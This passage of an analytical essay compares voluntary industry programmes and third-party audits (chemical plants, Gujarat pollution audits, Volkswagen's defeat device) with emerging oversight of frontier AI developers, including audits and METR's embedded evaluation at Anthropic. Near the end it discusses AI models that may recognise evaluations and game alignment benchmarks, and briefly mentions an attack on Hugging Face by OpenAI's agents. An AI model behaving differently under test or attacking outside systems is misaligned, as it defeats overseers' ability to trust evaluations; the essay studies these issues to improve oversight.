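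McDonnell and colleagues then tested whether the new structures made companies more receptive to later proposals. A company can agree to a proposal, let shareholders vote on it, or ask the US Securities and Exchange Commission for permission to exclude it. If P is the number of proposals it agrees to, N the number it tries to exclude and V the total, its receptivity is

(P² − PN) / V² if P is larger than N

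(PN − N²) / V² if N is larger than P

and zero if they are equal. A company that receives four proposals, agrees to three and tries to exclude one scores (9 − 3) / 16 = 0.375. The scale runs from −1, for a company that tries to exclude every proposal, to 1, for one that agrees to them all.

The study compared 121 cases in which a company adopted one of the structures with 121 similar cases in which a company did not. Adopters' receptivity scores rose by 0.23 relative to the comparison group, and a gap of about that size remained up to four years later. However, adopters' scores rose by only about 0.09, while the comparison group's fell by about 0.15. Most of the measured effect therefore came from adopters not becoming more resistant when similar companies did.

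This is closer to Gamson's "acceptance" than to his "new advantages". When McDonnell and colleagues repeated the comparison using an outside agency's ratings of social responsibility, they found no significant improvement among adopters. They took this as evidence that the structures, rather than a general improvement in conduct, had made companies more receptive. It is also a warning to anyone measuring compliance that a company can agree to more requests without its conduct visibly improving. The ratings are crude, though, and they leave open whether the structures led to real social gains.

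These results also complicate the idea of decoupling. A company may create a committee only for show, but its directors can then take the blame if something goes wrong, which gives them a reason to ask questions. Observers should therefore look at what a committee does over several years before dismissing it as symbolic.

A researcher could record whether each AI developer has a board committee for safety and how the developer responds to specific outside requests afterwards. The White House accord requires a committee at all six companies that signed it, so having one will soon reveal little about them. Their responses would be more informative, but a developer whose shares are not publicly traded gets no shareholder proposals that outsiders can count. A researcher would have to rely on open letters and other published requests, and would miss those that campaigners and companies settled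 in private. An AI company may also revise its safety policy several times in one year, so a researcher could find it hard to attribute any change over four years to one committee.

The number of protests against a developer is a poor indicator of its conduct. *Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) found that companies that cultivated a socially responsible image were more likely to face boycotts. King and McDonnell suggest that such an image raises expectations and makes lapses more noticeable, and that campaigners get more publicity by targeting a well-regarded company. A developer that advertises its caution could therefore attract more protests than a less careful rival that people expect less of.

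Frontier developers face little organised consumer pressure, but that may matter less than it seems. In Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*, Brayden King says that people who believed they had joined a boycott bought much the same things as people who did not support it. He thinks boycotts work mainly by drawing bad publicity. Bad publicity could also hurt an AI developer, perhaps by discouraging recruits or persuading legislators to act, but these studies of ordinary companies do not show how much.

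### When a reluctant company gives way

The norm-cascade model counts how many parties have adopted a norm. Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford also considered which companies had adopted a practice. In *The Nixon-in-China Effect* (2008), they studied how initially controversial benefits for employees' domestic partners, including same-sex partners, spread among Fortune 500 companies between 1990 and 2005. They found that other companies learned more from adoption by a company known for resisting activists than from adoption by a sympathetic one. The title refers to President Nixon's visit to China, which carried weight because he was a well-known anti-communist.

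A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose that if the benefits are good for business, 90% of sympathetic companies and 30% of resistant ones adopt them. If the benefits are bad for business, 60% of sympathetic companies adopt them anyway, on principle, but 3% of resistant ones do. An executive who starts at even odds and sees a sympathetic company adopt the benefits should put the chance that they are good for business at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60), or 60%. If the company is resistant, the chance is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.03), or about 91%.

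By the same reasoning, other developers would learn more from Meta signing the current EU Code of Practice than from another signature by a company that already supported it. This would not hold if the Code were loosened first, because a company can sign a looser agreement without changing its mind, as Meta and xAI may have done with the White House accord. Meta's signature would also be only one event, whereas Briscoe and Safford could compare many adoptions over 15 years. Only a few frontier developers have a reputation for resisting such rules, and if one of them gave way, a new law or a fine might be the reason.

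How campaigners win a concession can also affect whether other organisations copy it. In *For activists disruption gains attention but education changes minds*, Briscoe, Gupta and Anner (2016) summarise their study of a 2009 student campaign against Russell Athletic, a clothing manufacturer that had closed a factory in Honduras after its 1,300 workers tried to unionise. The students put pressure on universities that bought from Russell. Sit-ins persuaded a few of the universities they targeted, but administrators elsewhere thought a university should not give in to intimidation. The students then brought factory workers to speak on campuses, which persuaded both targeted universities and others that had faced no protest. More than 75 major universities pledged to cut ties with Russell, and the company conceded.

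This suggests checking whether developers that nobody has campaigned against adopt the same practice. If they do, they may have found the case for it convincing, whereas a targeted company may only want the protests to stop. But the effects of the two tactics are hard to separate in the Russell campaign, because the sit-ins came first and, as Briscoe and colleagues acknowledge, may have prepared the way for the speakers. Universities could also change clothing suppliers fairly cheaply, whereas an AI developer that copies an expensive safeguard may fall behind its rivals, so it could be convinced and still not adopt the safeguard.

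Campaigners can also take scorecards to companies as evidence. Kogen's 2024 study examined how campaigners used the Ranking Digital Rights index, which rates technology and telecommunications companies on their published privacy and free expression policies. If campaigners use an index to demand changes, a higher score may show only that the company responded to the pressure, so researchers cannot treat it as independent confirmation that the campaign succeeded.

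### PauseAI's campaign against Google DeepMind

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. Its supporters demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. On 29 August its British branch published an open letter in which 60 UK parliamentarians made three main requests of Google: to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every release, and to say which outside bodies tested each model and when.

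Google told *Time* magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5. Google did not announce that it would grant any of the three requests.

The campaign appears to have failed on Gamson's first measure, because a statement to a journalist does not count as consultation and there is no public sign that Google negotiated with PauseAI.

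The second measure is harder to apply. Google published model cards when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, which is part of what the campaigners wanted. But it published no new evaluation for the Deep Think update, and it doesn't appear to have adopted a fixed timetable. The result so far could be classed as either pre-emption or collapse, depending on whether prompt reports for some models count as a new advantage.

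Even the prompt reports may have had little to do with PauseAI. Journalists and researchers had also criticised the delay, and from January 2026 California's SB 53 required large developers to publish a report by the time they released a new frontier model. Gemini 3 Pro is the more useful case because Google launched it before the requirement took effect, although the governor had signed the law in September 2025 and Google may have been preparing for it. Internal emails about the decision to publish could show whether the protest or the letter made a difference. Without them, outsiders can tell that Google's reporting became more punctual after the campaign, but not whether the campaign was the reason.

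## Members and non-members of voluntary programmes in other industries

Google published its model cards more promptly after PauseAI's campaign, but nobody can observe what it would have done without the protests. Chemical plants allow a better comparison. The United States has thousands of them, some owned by companies that joined a voluntary programme and others by companies that did not, and federal law requires both kinds to report their toxic emissions. Researchers have used such records to test whether members of voluntary programmes behave better than non-members. The results vary by programme, partly because the programmes are designed differently.

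### How a selection effect imitates success

Suppose that some factories join a programme to reduce pollution in year 3. These figures are invented:

| Average emissions per factory | Year 1 | Year 3 (joining) | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that join | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Factories that never join | 100 | 95 | 90 |

In year 5 members emit 50 units less than non-members, which the programme's organisers could present as their achievement. But members were already 35 units cleaner when they joined. Comparing members with their own past removes that head start and leaves a fall of 20 units. Non-members also cut 5 units over the same two years, perhaps because cleaner equipment became cheaper, so members would probably have made some of their cuts anyway. Subtracting one change from the other gives

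(40 − 60) − (90 − 95) = −15

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the programme, members' emissions would have changed as much as non-members' did. That assumption is false here, because between years 1 and 3, before anyone had joined, future members cut 20 units and the others cut 5, the same gap of 15. The programme achieved nothing. The gap arose because the factories that joined were already cutting their emissions faster. Von Stein found a similar early improvement among states about to sign the IMF's Article VIII.

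Researchers have two other ways to correct for differences between firms that join and firms that don't. They can match each member with non-members of similar size, profits and industry, though they can only match on features recorded in the data. They can also look for an instrument, which is something that makes firms more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect their conduct. They then use only the variation in membership that the instrument predicts, though good instruments are rare.

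Selection can also make a programme look worse than it is. If the dirtiest companies join to improve their reputations, members may pollute more than non-members even if the programme helps.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, a few years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash observes that trade associations' environmental codes have emerged only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

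All members of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but by the time of the first major study it had not expelled any for failing to meet the requirements.

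In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox measured emissions of 246 chemicals that facilities had to report to the federal government, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. A pound of arsenic, for example, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a facility would normally emit given its size and line of business. A facility's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, so large plants did not score badly just because of their size.

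Companies with higher emissions than expected were more likely to be members. In the main comparison, which adjusted for features such as size and earlier emissions, members also improved significantly more slowly than non-members. A stricter model compared each company with itself over time to remove permanent differences between companies. Its estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant, though it relied on only the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. The study therefore provides no evidence that membership sped up improvement, and only weak evidence that it slowed it down.

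The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would probably have made Responsible Care look like a success. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, it reduced pollution by non-members, which would make the programme look less effective when members are compared with them.

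Another possible explanation for the members' poor starting scores is that they reported their emissions more carefully than other companies and therefore looked dirtier. King and Lenox acknowledge this possibility and say that their models explain only a small part of the variation in improvement. Emissions often stay flat for years and then drop when a plant installs new equipment.

### Certified environmental management

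ISO 14001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, imposes obligations similar to Responsible Care's, but outside auditors check certified facilities. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) analysed more than 3,000 US facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. They adjusted for facilities' earlier records and the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. They called the standard's monitoring and sanctions a "weak sword", so their result suggests that even mild enforcement may help.

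In a companion study of nearly 3,700 facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified facilities complied with the law better than they would have without joining. Legal compliance is a separate outcome from lower emissions.

Later work does not consistently support the finding on emissions. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu list four studies published between 2005 and 2015 that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance. They suggest the effect may depend on how much a facility already pollutes. A heavy polluter might seek a certificate to reduce public pressure and get fewer inspections, while a very clean facility may have little left to cut (Nemati 2019). An average across all facilities could then hide a real effect among moderate polluters.

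Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the standard's effect varied with the strictness of a country's environmental regulation, so a result from one country may not hold in another.

Most facilities with an environmental management system do not have it externally certified, according to Darnall and Kim (2012) in *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements*. The certified minority chose to be audited, and statistical adjustments may not capture everything that made them willing.

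### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000 to encourage companies to follow principles on human rights, labour and the environment, and later on corruption. It was meant to work through learning and shared norms. To join, a company sends a letter of support from its chief executive. The company must then report on its progress, but nobody verifies the reports. Until 2009, a company could go four years without filing one before the Compact removed it. The Compact's director, Georg Kell, said in 2010 that it "does not make judgments" and had deliberately kept the barrier to entry low.

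Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, examined 2,950 listed US companies between 2000 and 2010, of which only 42 were members. They used a commercial agency's ratings, which cover nine possible strengths and eleven possible concerns on the environment and human rights. Strengths are mostly policies and programmes, such as recycling, though a company could also earn one for acknowledging that climate change affected its operations. Concerns include substantial emissions, hazardous waste and major controversies over labour standards. Fixing these costs more than earning a strength.

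Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009) had already validated part of this distinction. They found that a company's environmental concerns were associated with its past and future pollution and its compliance with regulations, while its environmental strengths were not. A count of strengths alone would therefore have had little validity as a measure of conduct.

In a difference-in-differences analysis, Berliner and Prakash found that joining was associated with about 1.1 more strengths and 0.5 more concerns per company. Matching each member with five similar non-members reduced both estimates, but they remained positive. Berliner and Prakash concluded that members took cheap, visible steps while their more serious problems got worse.

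The evidence that the Compact failed to improve conduct is stronger than the evidence that joining made it worse. Members had more strengths and more concerns than other companies even before they joined, so the same proportional growth would produce a larger absolute rise among them. In a model of proportional change, concerns rose by about 18%, which was significant only at the lenient 10% level, and strengths rose by about 15%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

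Berliner and Prakash also used two instruments, based on how many companies in the same sector had already joined in the United States and in seven other countries. They argue that other companies' decisions to join can affect a firm's conduct only by encouraging it to join too. That is open to doubt, because an industry-wide scandal could both push companies to join and add to the concerns that raters record. The instruments also produced estimates three to five times as large as the main ones, which is a reason for caution.

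Membership might have attracted more scrutiny, leading raters to notice more problems. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and found that members' strengths got more attention but their concerns did not. The test could not adjust for permanent differences between companies, so it does not fully rule out this explanation.

### Self-policing under government inspection

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies keep their promises. They studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to self-policing. They measured compliance practices and results after the commitment.

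Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

Short and Toffel argue that surveillance helped while an explicit threat did not because inspections can support managers' own motivation to obey, whereas a direct threat undermines it. A company that makes a promise to escape punishment may also lose interest in keeping it once the danger has passed. Selection could explain part of the result too, since regulators probably threaten companies they already have reason to distrust.

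Judging by the finding on poor compliers, the companies that most need to change their conduct seem the least likely to keep a promise to do so, which limits what voluntary programmes can achieve.

### Programme features that go with real change

| Programme | Outside check | Penalty for members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | None required | Expulsion, never used for poor performance | No faster improvement, possibly slower |
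| ISO 14001 | Auditors | Weak | Lower emissions in Potoski and Prakash's study, no effect in several others |
| UN Global Compact, 2000–2010 | None | Removal for failing to file reports | More concerns and more superficial strengths |
| Commitments to self-police, 1993–2003 | Government inspectors | Legal penalties for violations | Kept more often under close surveillance |

King and Lenox concluded that programmes may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who can find out how members behave and have no stake in protecting them. They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful in reducing accident risk. The institute had few members and a powerful government regulator behind it. It twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a member. The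 regulator then inspected the member and, in one case, ordered a shutdown.

Responsible Care, which introduced third-party monitoring in 2005, provides the closest thing to a test of outside audits. Berliner and Prakash report a finding by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) that members then began to pollute less than non-members. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different programmes because the industry and the basic obligations stayed much the same. But audits could also have discouraged the worst companies from remaining members, and some of the improvement would then come from their departure.

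Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) also attributed Responsible Care's earlier failure to weak monitoring and sanctions. King and Lenox's research may have helped to change the programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report according to which the research played a direct role. He adds that successful programmes often combine outside checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The threat of regulation applies to a whole industry, so it need not have the same effect as the threat of sanctions against a particular facility, which Short and Toffel studied.

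Programme design does not explain every result. Companies in the US Department of Energy's Climate Wise programme appear to have done little more than they would have done anyway, while those in an Environmental Protection Agency programme on toxic chemicals cut emissions more than non-members. Audits, penalties and close regulation also tend to occur together, and a handful of programmes is too few to show how much each contributes. The case for outside checks is fairly good, but these studies do not show how large their effect would be in another industry.

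### What AI regimes have in common with these programmes

| AI regime | Outside check | Penalty | Removal of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | None | None | None specified |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | None | None | None specified |
| EU Code of Practice, alongside the AI Act | AI Office can demand information | Fines under the Act | None announced |
| California SB 53 | State officials can investigate | Up to $1 million per violation | Not applicable to a law |
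| White House accord (2026) | Outside auditor or evaluator | None | None specified |

The 2023 and 2024 pledges most resemble the Global Compact, but their enforcement is weaker. The Compact eventually removes companies that file no reports, while Mistral and Z.ai remain Seoul signatories even though they have not published frameworks. High scores for some White House signatories do not change this comparison, since the scores may reflect practices the companies had before signing.

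The White House accord includes an outside check, which Responsible Care lacked for its first 15 years. In this respect it is closer to ISO 14001, but ISO 14001 auditors apply a common standard and the accord does not set one. Experiments in other industries have found that who chooses and pays auditors affects what they report.

The EU and California have the strongest penalties. Short and Toffel's results suggest that these penalties will best support voluntary promises if officials also monitor developers closely and routinely, which may not happen in a regime that relies on companies' own reports. The results are also a reason to be wary of any new safety pledge OpenAI makes to settle California's lawsuit, since OpenAI would be making it under an explicit threat.

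### Why a comparable study of AI developers is hard

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities. A similar study of frontier AI would cover perhaps a dozen companies, and those that join differ from the others in obvious ways. The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers in its Summer 2026 index. Five of them signed the White House accord in September, including the top four. If signatories have better grades in 2027, that difference will therefore have existed before the accord.

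Chance could also produce an apparent difference between such small groups. If a researcher ranks the five signatories and the four other companies by conduct, and signing makes no difference, the two groups can be arranged in 126 equally likely ways. All five signatories rank above the other companies in only one of these, so that result would be convincing evidence of some difference between the groups. But if the non-signatory ranks higher in just three of the 20 possible pairs of a signatory and a non-signatory, the chance of a result at least that favourable to signatories rises to 7 in 126, or 5.6%, which misses the usual 5% threshold.

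Even a perfect separation between signatories and non-signatories would not show that the accord caused it. All five signatories are American and the other four companies are Chinese or French, so the comparison could not distinguish the accord's effect from the effects of American law, investors or customers. Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign, would be better comparisons, but they are only two companies and both have signed other safety pledges.

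Counting model releases instead of companies would increase the sample size but wouldn't solve this problem. Fifty releases from one developer come from the same managers and the same safety team, so they provide much less information than one release each from 50 developers. Berliner and Prakash had 21,738 yearly observations, but their findings about the Compact still depended on 42 members.

Sixteen companies signed in Seoul on the same day, so there are few late joiners to compare with companies still outside. The regimes also overlap, so a change in developers' behaviour in 2026 could come from SB 53, the EU's new enforcement powers or public anger over the attack on Hugging Face. If a pledge raises expectations of every developer, non-members may improve too, as they did in the chemical industry.

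The largest obstacle to a similar comparison of AI developers is the outcome measure. Chemical facilities had to report their emissions from 1987, two years before Responsible Care began, whether or not their owners later joined. These records covered more than 95% of the industry's production and let King and Lenox observe conduct before and after the launch. AI researchers have no agreed measure comparable to pounds of a chemical emitted. The incident summaries due under SB 53 will be anonymous, and system cards exist mainly for developers that choose or are required to publish them.

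Marks on AI-generated images are an exception, because Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded a baseline before the EU's duty to mark them applied. A regulator could create a similar baseline for conduct inside companies by collecting the same few facts from every developer before a new rule takes effect, such as how many days testers had with each model and whether managers overrode their advice. Because there are so few companies, detailed case studies would probably reveal more than regressions. Rees studied the nuclear industry's self-regulation this way, and an AI researcher with access to auditors' files could examine what each company changed after an adverse report.

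## Tests of whether the indicators themselves can be trusted

An auditor's file is useful only if the auditor recorded what happened. To check, someone else has to measure the same thing independently and compare the results. Researchers have done this for factory audits, air-quality monitors and car emissions tests, and found official figures that made conduct look better than it was. Such comparisons are rarer for AI developers.

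### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to send its pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. As safeguards, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, less than proper sampling usually cost, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

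Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
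2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare the accuracy of both systems.

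| Share of pollution readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 29 | 5 |

Under the old system, then, auditors falsely passed about 29% of all readings. The new system cut false passes by about 80%.

The distribution of the old readings was suspicious too. For airborne particles, 73% of auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of back-checks. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the back-checks found 59%. The back-checks ruled out the innocent explanation for this clustering, that plants were spending only as much on pollution control as they needed to pass.

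Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. The difference therefore did not arise simply because more honest firms joined the experiment.

Plants responded to the more accurate audits by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings in the comparison group, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

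Yet the share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most reason to improve, and many could cut their emissions substantially and still exceed the limit. As with Los Angeles's smog record, conduct improved with little change in the compliance rate.

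The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but Duflo and colleagues did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the results could weaken over a longer period, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year. The dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely to stay out of the old system's records, much as employers with bad results may have done under New York City's hiring law.

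### Air quality on unmonitored days

An accurate reading can still mislead if the people responsible for what it measures know when it will be taken. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air monitors run every day, but others run only once every three, six or 12 days on a public schedule. An area may face stricter regulation if the readings show that it exceeds national standards.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellites to measure air quality around monitors that run only every sixth day. The satellites also collected data on the five days when the monitors were off. Air quality was significantly worse on those days. The gap came from short-term reductions in pollution on monitored days, especially in periods of high pollution, when a city was at greater risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments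 helped to coordinate the reductions.

According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have many wood-product factories or mines. That correlation could help a regulator decide where to add daily monitors, though it doesn't identify the polluters responsible. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), which audits the Environmental Protection Agency, examined whether intermittent monitoring had led to underreported pollution.

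Switching off a monitor is another way to avoid a bad reading. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) uses the timing of missing data to detect whether local governments skip measurements when they expect the air to get worse. An AI regulator could similarly check whether gaps in a developer's logs coincide with risky training runs more often than chance would explain.

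### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of deliberate gaming. In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from two of them on ordinary roads. One emitted up to about 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other up to about 20 times, although both models had passed the official laboratory test. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software that detected the test from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position, and fully activated the emissions controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

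The laboratory had measured the emissions correctly, and a second laboratory would have got the same reassuring result because the software would have detected that test too. A back-check of the kind used in Gujarat can catch an auditor who invents a number. A second measurement can catch a product or company that behaves differently under test only if it takes place in ordinary conditions or without warning.

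An AI evaluation arranged in advance gives little information about how a developer's staff normally handle a model. METR (2026), for example, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release with ten business days of access, so the company knew when the testing would take place. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed its behaviour for the test.

The model may also behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. Training could produce this behaviour without anyone at the developer intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers deliberately wrote to detect emissions tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks (tests of whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), but that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. An evaluator could compare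 test results with records of the same model's everyday work inside the company, though this requires far more access than a benchmark does.

### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

The Gujarat experiment suggests asking who selects the auditor, who pays, what the auditor can examine and who sees the results. The answers vary considerably among the new arrangements for AI developers.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Access | Who sees the results |
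|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Scheduled visits | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Scheduled visits, plus surprise back-checks by others | The plant and the regulator |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer; the public gets a summary |
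| White House accord | The company | Not specified | Not specified | A committee of the company's board |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits use their own funds | Similar to an employee's, with some exclusions | The public, apart from redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited than METR's at first | Narrower publication rights than METR's at first |

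#### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois has enacted SB 315. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. No audit has therefore taken place under the law yet.

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the bill before it became law. Under that version, the developer hires the auditor, but the auditor's payment can't depend on the result, and neither can have any other financial interest in the other. This prevents a developer from paying only for a favourable report, but the auditor still has an interest in being hired again next year, which was also a problem in Gujarat.

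Auditors' access is stronger. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor notes that auditors must receive unredacted versions of documents that the developer redacts before publishing. Outsiders will see much less. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

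*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audit as a check of whether a developer follows its own published framework, not of whether its safeguards are adequate. The audit could therefore detect a developer failing to follow its policy (policy–practice decoupling), but not a policy that is followed yet fails to achieve its purpose (means–ends decoupling).

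#### The accord's outside auditor

The White House accord sets fewer conditions. The text quoted by The Western Journal does not specify who pays the outside auditor or what records the auditor may see. The companies agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices, so they will help write the rules for their own audits.

In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) says the accord has a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. The question is still reasonable, because Gujarat's auditors were certified and reported falsely anyway.

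#### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Anthropic has at least started, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR was receiving access like an employee's.

Six METR staff have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. These terms are better than those for METR's earlier evaluation of Opus 5.5,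 which let Anthropic review and edit the published summary.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, directly and already runs a joint business group with it. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet those criteria, because it is large and has many other clients. But a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, and Accenture doesn't meet that stricter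 standard.

An unpaid evaluator can also depend on the developer. METR evaluated Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee to lose, but it can't do such work unless a developer gives it access. If the developer can end the arrangement after an unwelcome report, the evaluator has some reason to be cautious about what it reports. A fixed term that the developer can't shorten would reduce this pressure.

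The first detailed results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews. An Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) said this work began before the embedded-evaluator pledge and was separate from it. The assessment therefore doesn't show that Anthropic has fulfilled the pledge, but it is a useful test of what evaluators can achieve with a high level of access.

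Employees' estimates of their own productivity can be a very poor indicator of how fast a company's AI is improving. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Faster work on individual tasks need not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Even the lower figure came from Anthropic's own version of a capability index, so it wasn't a fully independent measurement.

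METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also compared a company's account of itself with outside judgement. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This disagreement between two informed readers of the evidence does not prove a breach.

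Outsiders can't easily settle that kind of disagreement. In the larger assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk and describe, at least in general terms, what was missing. Readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement if METR is more independent but doesn't replace seeing the evidence.

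OpenAI's promise is harder to assess because, as of mid-November 2026, the company does not appear to have published an account of embedded evaluators at work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but that inquiry covered only one incident. Reuters, cited by NDTV, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

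#### What a back-check would require

None of these arrangements includes random assignment or routine back-checks. Random assignment would be awkward if only two or three organisations are competent to do the work, and an evaluator may need months to learn a developer's internal systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigning an auditor for several years may be better in complex settings, since each new one has to learn the client's business.

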